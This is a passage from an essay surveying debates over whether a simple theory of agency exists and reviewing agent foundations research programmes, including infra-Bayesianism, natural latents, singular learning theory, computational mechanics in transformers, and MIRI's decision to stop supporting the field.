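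Ngo accepted much of this and restated his doubt. He said that one animal can be fitter than another, but the idea of a perfectly fit animal makes no sense. He suspected that perfect rationality makes no sense either, and that MIRI was mostly studying intelligence at this imaginary limit when it should have been studying how existing minds work. Demski answered that agent foundations had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from older decision theory and was trying to dismantle it, as in logical induction, which deals with limited reasoners. He admitted that MIRI usually began with an ideal and tried to make it more realistic. Ngo doubted that this would get far if the ideal was incoherent.

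### Kosoy's and Shah's arguments

Kosoy argued that a simple theory of agency must exist. Sciences get messier from physics to biology to economics, but a general theory should still be simpler than a description of any one case, as a theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth. She considered rationality even more fundamental than physics, because people need it to discover physics. The general theory can leave out the complications of a particular mind, which come from its hardware, goals, environment and flaws.

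Ngo replied that people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, even though mathematics is much more complicated than the game. This seems right, because a method for discovering simple truths need not be simple itself. Kosoy's argument therefore shows that a compact theory is possible, not that one must exist.

A reader whom Ngo had persuaded added that algorithms don't usually get simpler as they get better. The standard way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. A more complicated method takes about *n*^2.8, and a far more complicated one about *n*^2.4. For *n* = 1,000, that is roughly a billion steps, 250 million or 16 million, ignoring constant factors. Kosoy answered that the simple method is enough for someone who only wants the running time to grow as some fixed power of *n*. She expects a theory of intelligence to help engineers the way complexity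 theory helps programmers, by showing them which problems they can hope to solve efficiently, but not the best way to solve them.

Another reader pointed out that a full account of how birds work would be enormously complicated, but engineers built aircraft that fly faster than birds without knowing most of it. The example is encouraging for people who want to design a mind from scratch. It is less helpful for people studying a trained network, because they have to explain a complicated system that already exists, as a biologist does with a bird.

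Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python never has to think about circuits, because the addition practically always works, so engineers can build many layers on top of it. Shah thought that imprecise theories support conclusions only one step away, such as inferring from natural selection that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. MIRI's theory would have to improve machine learning, which would then have to lead to a safe AGI, and Shah thought this was too many steps. Filan replied that computers work even though transistors sometimes fail, because engineers allow for the failures, and that a mathematical theory with known margins of error could support further layers in the same way. Shah doubted that the margins would be narrow enough to be useful.

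*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that maps the dispute, distinguishes Ngo's doubt from Shah's. Ngo seemed to doubt that a simple general theory of agency existed, while Shah doubted that having one would help anyone align an AGI. Only Ngo's doubt, which he no longer holds, could leave the whole field with nothing to study.

### Newton, Darwin and Turing

By 2026 Ngo had come to endorse something very close to the view he had criticised. He now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics and politics can help with technical alignment.

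When Ngo praised agent foundations in his 2026 essay on the field's lost aims, a reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. The reader thought any such theory would need absurd simplifying assumptions, and that studying human intelligence closely would be more useful. Ngo asked whether the reader would have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin or mathematical reasoning before Turing. He argued that the greatest theories are so simple that almost nobody could have imagined them beforehand, so people who find a subject messy can't easily tell whether it is messy or they just don't understand it yet. Ngo thinks that assuming a subject is truly messy has turned out badly in many fields, though not in all.

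His list also includes expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. This is his most relevant example because it is already a compact and useful theory of agents. But its failures led to the work on embedded agency, so we can't conclude from it that a better theory will be equally simple.

Some simplifying assumptions are exactly true of the cases that matter, which weakens the charge that the assumptions are absurd. *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* compares AIXI with the Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's action. This is true of backgammon, where how the pieces reached their places makes no difference. The essay calls the Markov decision process much less elegant than AIXI and much more limited, but probably far more useful in practice. If more elegant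 theories tend to be less useful, finding an elegant theory of agency would not by itself help anyone make AI safe.

Ngo had already answered a version of his own historical argument in 2018. A reader had imagined two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that planets must move in circles and the other saying that nature was too complicated for any simple rule. The first group was wrong about circles, but its successors found the real orbits, while the second had no reason to keep looking. Ngo replied that planets happen to be easy to describe mathematically. He said that sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors studying why some start-ups succeed, can learn a lot by trial and error but could waste years on elegant equations.

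This is still a good reply, because Newton's success is evidence only if agency resembles planetary motion more than it resembles happiness, which is the point in dispute. Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, place today's AI between Volta, who made his battery in 1800, and Maxwell, whose equations later explained electricity. Their comparison assumes that a similar theory of intelligence exists to be found.

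Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) make the same objection in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, on behalf of those they call pluralists, who think intelligence is many different abilities with no common measure. Physics has universal laws because matter consists of simple parts that interact in the same way everywhere. Pluralists deny that anyone has shown that the same is true of minds.

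### The elegant theories that failed

Alex Altair, who works in agent foundations, writes in *Agent foundations* that it is hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to the research. A critic answered that Altair and others have drawn too much hope from a few famous successes. People like to tell how Einstein was so sure of general relativity that he would have felt sorry for God if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted it. They remember the pure mathematics that physicists later found a use for but forget the much larger amount that nobody has used. Kepler, for example, once proposed a beautiful but incorrect theory that explained the spacing of the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another.

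The critic applied this to Turing as well. Computation is an everyday idea that turned out to have a neat mathematical definition, but it may be a rare exception among the ideas people have tried to define. A researcher who compares agency to computation assumes that agency will also be an exception.

A defender replied that selection affects experiments too, since most are forgotten, and that many of the most important ideas in science began with someone thinking hard. Schrödinger predicted from general principles that the material of heredity would be an "aperiodic crystal", a regular structure without a repeating pattern, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The defender argued that such successes are valuable enough to justify the search even if the success rate is low.

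The critic said that experiments serve to discard bad ideas. Theorists who can't imagine an experiment that bears on their work can't find out if they are making a mistake like Kepler's, who tried to explain the spacing of the planets with nested solids. There are also few clear historical cases of theory or engineering succeeding without the other. A reader of Ngo's essay pointed out that even Watt's improved steam engine owed a good deal to Joseph Black's research on heat.

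The selection effect seriously weakens Ngo's argument as evidence that a theory exists. We can't tell how often simple theories work from a list of the ones that did, and nobody has compiled a list of the failures. The selection effect is less of a problem for the defender's argument, which is only that the search is worth the effort. That could be true even if the theory probably doesn't exist, as long as researchers can tell when they have failed.

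### The bacterium and the bubble

Wentworth's favourite test case is the bacterium E. coli. He asks whether it is an agent, whether it has a model of the world, and what its goal is, if any. E. coli swims in a fairly straight line for a moment, tumbles until it faces a random direction, then swims again. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising, so on average it drifts towards food.

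One reader was puzzled that people discuss agency at length without settling basic cases. The reader suggested that a bubble of steam in a pot of boiling water, which could be said to maximise its volume, does not differ in kind from a bacterium looking for sugar. If that is right, "agent" may be just a label for things that people find convenient to describe in terms of goals.

The bacterium differs from the bubble in at least one way. The bubble grows because of the heat and pressure acting on it now, but the bacterium needs a memory, because it compares the sugar around it with the sugar a few seconds ago. This still doesn't settle what the bacterium's goal is. If an experimenter replaced the sugar with a chemical that set off the same receptors but had no food value, the bacterium would swim towards that too. Its goal might be sugar, food, active receptors or descendants, and its behaviour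 in its usual surroundings would be the same for all four. A good theory of agency should either identify which of these is the goal or explain why the choice doesn't matter. Safety researchers have the same difficulty with a trained network whose behaviour fits several goals.

Perhaps the bacterium isn't maximising anything. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature rather than making it as warm as possible, and much of what living cells do is similar. IPAM (2025), a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, discusses such "homeostatic" alternatives to optimisation in a white paper that covers computation in cells. A theorist who begins by asking what every agent maximises could therefore be starting from a false assumption.

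Experts from different fields also describe the same system in incompatible ways. *Taxonomy of agents* gives an example in which one group of modellers sees learners responding to selection, behavioural economists might see players with a limited ability to reason about each other, and cognitive scientists would probably deny that there was any planning. Each description is useful for different predictions. A realist can reply that a deeper theory would explain why each works where it does.

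Realists and pluralists interpret animal behaviour differently. A desert ant keeps track of how far it has walked and in which directions, and uses this to go straight home. This works well on open, featureless ground but badly in a forest, where navigating by landmarks is more useful. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists see the two methods as approximate solutions to the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that the ant has no such problem, and that an observer has imposed it. The paper acknowledges a difficulty for pluralists, that if every way of surviving counts as intelligent in its own terms, the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything.

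### Whether understanding requires proofs

Wentworth wants a "gears-level" understanding of agents, one that shows how the parts produce the behaviour. A reader asked why this had to be mathematical, since people understand plenty of machines without formal theories. Wentworth agreed that such an understanding didn't have to be mathematical in general, but thought it mostly would be for the questions he cared about.

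His example was the question of why evolved organisms tend to consist of fairly separate parts, such as organs. He thought a good answer would be roughly like a proof that this happens in some broad class of evolving systems. It would state the conditions that make it happen and explain why each is necessary. Someone studying a system that didn't meet one of the conditions could then adjust the argument without starting again. He would also accept informal mathematical arguments. The reader replied that there was nothing left to object to if almost any reasonable argument counted.

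Wentworth's standard is therefore whether an explanation carries over to new cases, and proofs are just the usual way to meet it. Another reader suggested deriving the behaviour of E. coli from quantum chemistry. That would be highly rigorous, but even a perfect simulation of one bacterium would not show which features it shares with a market or a neural network.

Darwin explained natural selection without equations, which is hard to square with the view that understanding must be formal. In the discussion of Ngo's 2018 essay, one participant argued that Darwin's general insight had transformed biology by explaining a mass of strange creatures as the products of a single process. Shah thought the insight would have had little influence on biology or medicine without the mathematics and genetics that came later. They may both be right, since Darwin removed the confusion and later biologists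 made the theory precise. Researchers who follow the same order would need to get the concept of an agent right before expecting much from theorems about it.

### Evidence that would change people's minds

The success of deep learning doesn't settle whether a simple general theory of agency exists. According to *What just happened?*, companies have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. This shows that they didn't need a theory, but one may still exist, since farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before Darwin found the theory of natural selection. The steady improvement of larger models at many tasks doesn't settle the question either. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that realists take it as a sign that the models are converging on a universal method, while pluralists see improvement on particular tests.

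Sceptics should become more confident in a general theory if someone fixes a definition of agency in advance, applies it to bacteria, markets and trained networks, and correctly predicts what each will do when its surroundings change. Bacteria would be a good place to start, because an experimenter can replace the sugar with something else and see which account of a bacterium's goal still predicts its behaviour. Agreement between independent definitions would also be strong evidence. Turing and Alonzo Church defined computation in very different ways, but their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. The fields compared in *Taxonomy of agents* are far from such agreement about agents.

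Realists should lose confidence if every new kind of system needs its own definition, or if a network's apparent goals depend so heavily on the details of its training that equally capable networks have little in common. The lack of a theory so far is weaker evidence against them, because far fewer people have tried to find one than have worked on improving neural networks.

Some participants have said how changing their minds about whether such a theory exists would affect their views on research. Filan would be more interested in experiments on deep learning, and less in learning theory, if he stopped believing in a neat theory of rationality. Demski thinks that becoming a thorough sceptic would hardly change his view of MIRI's work. Shah said that learning there was a theory of rationality as good as the theory of evolution would change his beliefs considerably, but not his opinion on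 whether more people should work on MIRI's problems.

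## How progress is judged, and what the newer work has produced

People want a theory of agency for different purposes, so they disagree about what would count as progress towards one. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four reasons people had given for MIRI's original programme. Each implies a different standard for progress, and the newer programmes meet some of these standards better than others.

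### Four reasons for the research

The most modest reason is incidental utility, meaning that the research teaches people something relevant to AI safety, even if other research would teach them more. Wei Dai, for example, thought decision theory could help people understand how an AI system that makes decisions in a flawed way might fail.

The other three reasons are much bolder, because each implies that this research is necessary to align AI systems smarter than people. Deconfusion requires people to become much less confused about agency, but not to have an exact theory of it. Precise specification requires a theory exact enough for people to build an advanced agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Prediction requires a theory that people can use to forecast roughly what any agent will do, even if the agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

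Precise specification is an easier target than prediction because it needs only one safe design, while prediction has to cover whatever a company builds. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although critics such as Dewey could be read as attacking it. Wentworth did argue for it. He wants a theory like statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws of quantum mechanics but lets physicists calculate things they could never work out from those laws directly.

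The objections that Rice and Manheim collect suggest what failure would look like in each case.

| Reason | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Safety researchers learn nothing useful, or the work speeds up dangerous AI more than it helps |
| Deconfusion | The concepts stay muddled, or people align advanced AI without clarifying them |
| Precise specification | No exact theory exists, nobody can afford to run an agent based on it, or advanced AI arrives first |
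| Prediction | Some important kind of agent does things the theory can't forecast |

Incidental utility is hard to refute, but it gives a funder little reason to prefer this research to anything else. The main danger is that the work does harm, which is partly why Dai gave up decision theory. Prediction is the easiest to refute, since one important exception would be enough to refute it.

Deconfusion is awkward as a measure of progress because a researcher who is still confused can always ask for more time. It doesn't require that a simple theory exist. Demski wrote in 2018 that he didn't believe in "a true rationality out there in the world", and that he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after accepting that. Ngo objected in 2020 that safety research on machine learning clears up confusion too. If so, deconfusion may be necessary, but MIRI's kind of work may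 not be the best way to achieve it.

### Altair's case against experiments

Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that the field differs from both mathematics, which can succeed without describing anything real, and science, which normally checks theories against observations. The field studies something real, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

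Altair's main argument is that the field already has enough data. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules of the learning algorithms, and want to predict what will happen. They might ask what fraction of powerful systems would try to acquire resources regardless of their goals. Chemists needed experiments because everyday experience is compatible with many theories of matter, but Altair thinks that decades of living among agents and talking to other researchers are enough to work out a theory of agents. The systems that matter most also don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on could be fatal.

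Altair takes the theory of computation as a model. Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have discovered it without first inventing the transistor, but Archimedes could not have, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine. Altair also suggested that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Some readers replied that Turing had been trying to solve a problem in pure logic posed by David Hilbert. Altair kept to the original impression, though without much confidence. If the readers are right, the history still supports Altair's view that useful theory can come without experiments. But Hilbert's problem was definite enough for Turing to know when he had solved it, and agent foundations has no equally definite problem.

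The critic who accused Altair of trusting too much in famous successes also argued that there are things to experiment on. People are fairly intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and so do current AI models, which are cheap to test. If a theory explains nothing about either, the critic saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI system, which will probably be messy too. The critic also wanted to know which aspects of a mind a theory of agents describes well and which badly. Proving theorems about agents that fit the theory by definition can't show this.

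Another reader compared the field to string theory, which critics fault for dealing with energies no experiment can reach. Altair replied that the aim was a theory of agency that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Altair had meant only that running neural network code was irrelevant to the work at present. Altair also worried constantly about whether the assumptions matched reality. After a little over three years, Altair did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, and would not be surprised to need a few more years.

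This shows that Altair isn't indifferent to reality, but outsiders still can't distinguish slow progress from none. A participant in the discussion gave a more testable example. This person had predicted that language models, without special training, would do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from the distribution that Solomonoff induction starts from, and reported that they did. Dewey had used the resemblance between neural networks and Solomonoff induction as an example of an unhelpful description. The result shows that people can test ideas from the older theory on current models. It doesn't show that Dewey was wrong about the description's usefulness to engineers, and the participant called the connection very loose.

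Theorists can also learn from observation what they ought to explain. One reader's example was Kleiber's law, under which an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists measured this long before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the structure of the networks that carry blood and other supplies through the body. The reader thought agency might be like this, with some neat theorems and much behaviour that people can discover only by watching.

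### Kwa's year at MIRI

Thomas Kwa spent a year on a small MIRI team whose work was mostly deconfusion. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023) discuss how it went, and three of Kwa's teammates add their views. Kwa started in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and others joined later. Soares advised them for about four hours a day, one week in six.

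The team began by trying to characterise the sharp left turn and ended up looking for basic insights into idealised goal-directed thinking. It usually dropped a problem after a few days or months, because nobody could make progress or it turned out to be the wrong problem. Kwa felt they learned very little from these failures. He was disappointed with the results and went part-time in March 2023, after realising that the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems to work on.

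Much of the method was finding two conflicting intuitions and working through examples and attempted proofs until the conflict disappeared. In one exercise, a driver passes a cliff and feels that they could have swerved off it, but if the universe is deterministic, they could not have. Kwa thought this was only a confusion about the word "could". He became better at analysing such conflicts but never learned to find fruitful ones, and the intuitions his teammates tried to share seemed to him either silly or impossible to understand.

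Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, had a much better experience. He agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment, but said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. He began with a network of variables, in which the agent could replace one part with a more detailed version and leave the goal unchanged. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing that required the agent to model its own future planning, which led the team to the problems behind MIRI's earlier work on logical induction and on agents that trust their successors.

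Gillen's account is some evidence that those problems arise for anyone who tries to design such an agent, and that MIRI didn't choose them just because it liked logic. It would be stronger evidence if the team had not been working with Soares. Gillen said his example produced no ideas that were new to other people, so it supports deconfusion as training more than as research.

The year is weak evidence against deconfusion in general, because much else went wrong. The team had little research experience. Soares withheld many of his ideas from the team in case they helped others build more capable AI, and Gillen estimated that communication problems halved the team's speed. Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising. Hebbar was still pursuing a direction he had found in June and thought it concrete enough to work on.

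Kwa nevertheless expected more from interpretability, where researchers can record every artificial neuron, than from theory. John von Neumann reasoned from first principles that heredity must be digital, but biologists learned far more once they had X-ray images of DNA. Kwa suspected that theory would be similarly inadequate for designing an agent that only ever wanted to make diamonds.

A former neuroscience student replied that neuroscience suggests the opposite. After a century of collecting ever more detailed data, the field still understands very little, because without a theory nobody knows which facts matter. The student had found almost nothing in the enormous literature on the structure of the human cortex about whether different regions run the same algorithm. The student added that Schrödinger's idea of an "aperiodic crystal" had guided the search for the structure of DNA.

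Kwa accepted part of this and withdrew his claim that better data would have made relativity easy to discover. He suggested that young sciences are held back mainly by a lack of theory and mature ones by a lack of experiments. The study of agency looks young, so the argument favours some deconfusion work, but not deconfusion work done without data.

### What infra-Bayesian theorems guarantee

Infra-Bayesianism is meant to give guarantees for an agent whose hypotheses don't include the true world. In 2023 David Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics and had studied the theory for about three months, assessed its progress in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. He concluded that the guarantees are "pretty weak" but that the theory may be a step in the right direction.

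A version of his argument with weather and a hot stove shows why ordinary guarantees fail. Suppose an agent loses three points each day it rains and one point each day it touches the stove, and it can't affect the weather. All its hypotheses treat each day's weather as independent of the other days. Its policy is to touch the stove every day as long as rainy and sunny days have alternated perfectly, and never again once the pattern breaks. If the weather is random, with rain half the time, the agent will touch the stove only twice on average, so its regret per day over a long life is practically zero. But if rain and sun do alternate, it will touch the stove every day forever.

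Adding the alternating pattern to the agent's hypotheses fixes only that case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that no agent can treat every environment as possible, so some regular pattern will always be missing. Matolcsi's example is a sequence that depends on whether a number is divisible by a square larger than 1. It might rain on days 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, but not on days 4, 8 or 9. No machine with a fixed number of internal states can produce this sequence, so an agent that considers only such machines may have a policy of touching the stove whenever it sees it.

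An infra-Bayesian agent can do better with an incomplete hypothesis, such as "it never rains on days divisible by 4 or 9". The agent imagines an opponent, whom Matolcsi calls Murphy, who obeys this rule but otherwise makes things as bad as possible. If the agent never touches the stove, the worst Murphy can do is make it rain on all the other days, which are two-thirds of the total, so the agent loses 2 points a day. But if the agent has the bad policy, Murphy can produce the square-based pattern instead. The agent then loses 1.82 points a day from rain on about 61% of days, and another point from the stove. The total is 2.82, so the bad policy has a regret of at least 0.82 a day under this hypothesis. An agent that has learned to keep its regret low will therefore not have this policy, even though the true pattern is not among its hypotheses.

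The guarantee holds only if the agent has a rule that explains most of its good luck. Suppose it has learned that the stove burns and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. If the sun comes out and it finds a coin in its pocket, none of its hypotheses explains why Murphy would be so generous. In Matolcsi's parody, the agent then thinks, "I might as well celebrate by touching the hot stove," and the guarantee no longer covers what it does next.

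Matolcsi found no satisfactory way to state the obvious remedy, a hypothesis that limits how bad things can be on average. A limit over a fixed number of days fails if the good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole life would have to specify how long that life is. If hypotheses could do that, one might be that the stove can burn the agent only N times, where N is half the number of days in its life, and after that turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove.

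A defender of the theory replied that any agent must explore, and that early chemists probably looked foolish too. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already explored the stove thoroughly. The defender then proposed a stricter standard that would rule out the behaviour, but soon found that two hypotheses could both be true while no single policy met the standard for both. The defender concluded that an open-minded agent may have to touch the stove occasionally, because doing so could always have a benefit it hasn't discovered. The exchange is a partial answer to Altair's critics, since the participants found a bad idea using only mathematics, but it can't show whether the difficulty matters for any real system.

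Classical theory also works better than one might expect on the example Kosoy uses to motivate her own theory. In that example, every other digit of a string is zero and no computer could generate the rest. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction does learn to predict the zeros, although none of its hypotheses is true. But Matolcsi knew of no proof for the case in which those digits are only usually zero, and predicting digits is easier than choosing actions.

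More generally, Matolcsi doubted whether real systems will resemble the ideal closely enough for the theory to help predict their behavior. Napoleon had goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but Matolcsi did not think British generals would have predicted Napoleon's movements better if they had understood the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. He expects the first dangerous AI systems to be similarly untidy. This objection has less force against using the theory for precise specification, since Kosoy hopes engineers might build systems that follow it, though Matolcsi doubts they will do so in time.

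He also thought that many newcomers, himself included, had chosen infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical approach to alignment, a streetlight criticism that people rarely make of themselves. He did not accuse Kosoy of this.

### Embedded agents and a working program

Infra-Bayesianism was supposed to help with embedded agency, but its results there are mixed. Kosoy explained on AXRP that human values may not be expressible in terms of an agent's inputs and outputs, so a theory that describes only those may not capture them. She developed an extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, for agents that are part of the physical world. Uncomfortably, an agent under this extension can act only as if no event had negative value, so it could not treat the creation of a suffering person as bad in itself.

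Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the extension and has said that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange. Matolcsi argued that, with some reasonable extra assumptions, the same consequence follows from infra-Bayesianism itself. This consequence would be a serious defect in a design for an aligned agent. However, a vague theory could never produce such a definite, unwelcome result, so deriving it is some progress in deconfusion.

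Work on simpler problems has advanced further. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options such as levers, and each choice affects only that round's result. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents in such problems. In one special case, its general bound grows as *D*²√*N*, where *N* is the number of rounds and *D* measures the size of the problem. Earlier work had achieved *D*√*N* for that case, which is better by a factor of *D*. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the analysis to some problems in which the agent's situation changes from round to round.

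Neither kind of bound is much use unless a computer can run the algorithm in a reasonable time. The 2024 paper left open when this is possible, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up the question. It notes that efficient methods exist for a related problem, in which an opponent chooses the data but must spread its choices out, if the learner can quickly solve an underlying optimisation problem. But the learner in that problem knows from the start what the opponent may do, which an infra-Bayesian learner has to find out.

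*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent treats some uncertainty as ordinary probability and some as Knightian, meaning there is no basis for assigning probabilities. For example, one lever might always pay $4, while another pays either $10 or nothing, with unknown odds. A Bayesian agent that assumes even odds will choose the second lever, expecting $5, while an agent that treats the odds as Knightian will take the $4.

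Agents that plan for the worst case can easily contradict themselves when they learn something. Suppose an agent is equally likely to see red or blue, and after red it must choose X or Y. Under the first of two hypotheses, blue is worth 8 points, and after red X is worth 2 and Y is worth 6. Under the second, blue is worth nothing, and after red X is worth 6 and Y is worth 4. Before the agent sees the colour, a plan to choose X has an expected value of 5 points under the first hypothesis and 3 under the second, while a plan to choose Y has expected values of 7 and 2. The agent prefers X, which guarantees an expected value of at least 3. But if it sees red and ignores what blue would have been worth, the worst cases become 2 for X and 4 for Y, so it switches to Y. The program avoids this by recording, for each hypothesis, the value of what didn't happen, so that the agent still prefers X.

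Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. This is not surprising, since only their agent is designed to do well in the worst case. The program handles only problems in which each round starts afresh. It lends modest support to precise specification, mainly by showing that the definitions can be implemented, and that the program behaves like an ordinary Bayesian when there is no Knightian uncertainty.

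Their agent also takes only one box in Newcomb's problem and so gets the million dollars. Earlier versions of the theory achieved this by giving infinite value to any case where the predictor was wrong, so that an agent preparing for the worst ignored those cases. One critic objected that this put the desired answer in by hand. Kosoy replied that the device is no longer necessary, and that the important test is whether an agent can learn to do well. She said that a classical learner can succeed in the original problem but fails in some repeated games of the same kind, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably succeeds. Her proof excludes games where the prediction depends on what the agent would do after seeing something that can never happen. This is progress on one of MIRI's original problems, and it supports deconfusion because it shows which versions of the puzzle a learner can be expected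 to solve.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's work on natural abstractions has produced a theorem about when two minds must share a concept. A summary of several things is a natural latent if, once you know it, you learn nothing more about any one of the things from the others, and if you can still work it out when any one of them is missing. The bias of a coin is approximately a natural latent for 1,000 tosses. If you know the bias, earlier tosses won't help you predict the next, and you can estimate the bias almost as well from 999 tosses as from all 1,000.

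Suppose there are only two things, X and Y. One mind has a summary A that meets the first condition, so anyone who knows A learns nothing more about Y from X. Another mind has a summary B that anyone could work out from X alone or from Y alone. Because Y determines B, someone who knows A also learns nothing more about B from X. But X determines B too, so A must already determine B. If each mind's summary meets both conditions, each mind can translate the other's summary into its own.

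This bears directly on the diamond-maker's problem of finding diamond in its own model of the world, and it supports deconfusion by giving one exact meaning to "the same concept". Real summaries meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem needs versions that allow for small errors. In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a proof of one such result, about the effect of redrawing a summary at random. Gillen, from Kwa's team at MIRI, and Alfred Harwood showed that it was wrong. Lorell then proved a similar result using a different measure of error. The episode shows that people outside the project can check its mathematics.

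Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in 2023, before most of the work on natural latents. They argued that its theorems did not establish its central claims, that important definitions were missing or imprecise, and that there was too little experimental evidence. The newer definition answers part of this criticism. But the theorem applies only to minds whose summaries meet its conditions, and experiments must determine whether trained networks have such summaries. Until that is known, the theorem won't give Wentworth the predictive theory he wants.

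### Stages of training

Singular learning theory has led to more experiments. In 2024 Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with about three million parameters and estimated its learning coefficient λ, which measures how simple a solution is, repeatedly throughout training. They used changes in λ to divide training into stages, and found that the stages matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which words commonly follow each other, then longer common phrases. Later it developed components that let it detect a repeated passage and continue it.

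Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well. It shows that a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low λ, but not that these solutions are likely to be right about new data. The same theorems would apply to a network designed so that the settings with the lowest λ computed nonsense, and the learner would favour those settings until it had seen enough examples to overcome the preference. An explanation of why real networks do well must also include why the functions that are simple for them to represent suit the real world.

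This is a strong objection to a claim that supporters of the theory sometimes make, but the experiment doesn't depend on that claim. Researchers can use λ to notice that a network is changing without knowing why its preferences suit the world, so the result has incidental utility for monitoring training. It would support prediction if someone used λ to forecast a change. So far it has little bearing on MIRI's original problems, because a model can learn to continue a repeated passage without having a goal.

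### Beliefs inside a transformer

Computational mechanics has produced the clearest match between a theory and the inside of a network. In 2024 Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict symbols from a simple random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer sees only the symbols so far, and can work out from them how probable each state is. For the process they chose, these probabilities form an intricate fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The researchers found the same pattern in the network's internal activity, using only a linear map from that activity to the triangle.

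They also tested whether the network keeps more information than it needs for its next prediction. They used another process that produces bits in groups of three, where the first two are random and the third shows whether they differ. An observer who knows a new group is about to start and one who has just seen a group's first bit both give the next bit even odds, but they have different beliefs about what comes later. The network represented such beliefs differently, though the pattern was spread over several layers.

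The theory predicted the exact shape before the researchers looked for it, which is what Altair's critics had asked for. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and Shai extended the work to single-layer networks. Such a network can't update its beliefs one symbol at a time, as an ideal observer would, because it processes the symbols in parallel. They modified the equations to allow for this and predicted details of how the network combines earlier symbols. Their predictions drew on both a general theory and the limits of a particular architecture, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand Emmy's approximations as well as Alexei's ideal.

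These experiments support the prediction argument better than any other result in the newer work, although they tested a prediction about how a network represents its beliefs, not about what an agent will do. They also used artificial processes whose hidden states the researchers knew, and nobody has a list of the hidden states behind human language. A linear map can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it.

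The experiments on beliefs are only partly relevant to embedded world-models. The transformer is small and has to compress what it has seen, as Emmy does. But it takes no actions, and its predictions don't affect the process it observes, whereas the road crew read the map and acted on it.

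## What MIRI's withdrawal shows, and whether there is time

MIRI founded the field and later stopped supporting it. Its withdrawal may reflect a judgment against the original research, but an organisation can also abandon good research because it has run out of time, managed the work badly or had too little money. Kosoy thinks that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. If they were right, her own programme and Wentworth's would be in trouble too, since both took over some of MIRI's research problems.

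### What MIRI gave up on

In December 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI's research push had "largely failed". He meant the engineering-heavy research that MIRI began in 2017, not agent foundations. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size but did not try to expand it.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, and when it announced the change in January 2024, it mostly cited events outside the organization. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, which made it more plausible that companies could build a catastrophic AGI with few or no new algorithms. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, so campaigning looked more worthwhile. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

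MIRI's leaders considered giving the agent foundations team a new focus, or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's legal sponsorship, before they decided to part with it. MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar" and said it made the decision because of the speed of AI progress. Manheim similarly says that highly reliable agent design was a distant goal for MIRI, as building rockets might be for someone taking school physics. By his account, deconfusion was very slow, and everyone turned out to be badly wrong about the basics. He says that as language models improved, MIRI stopped believing it could build reliable systems in time.

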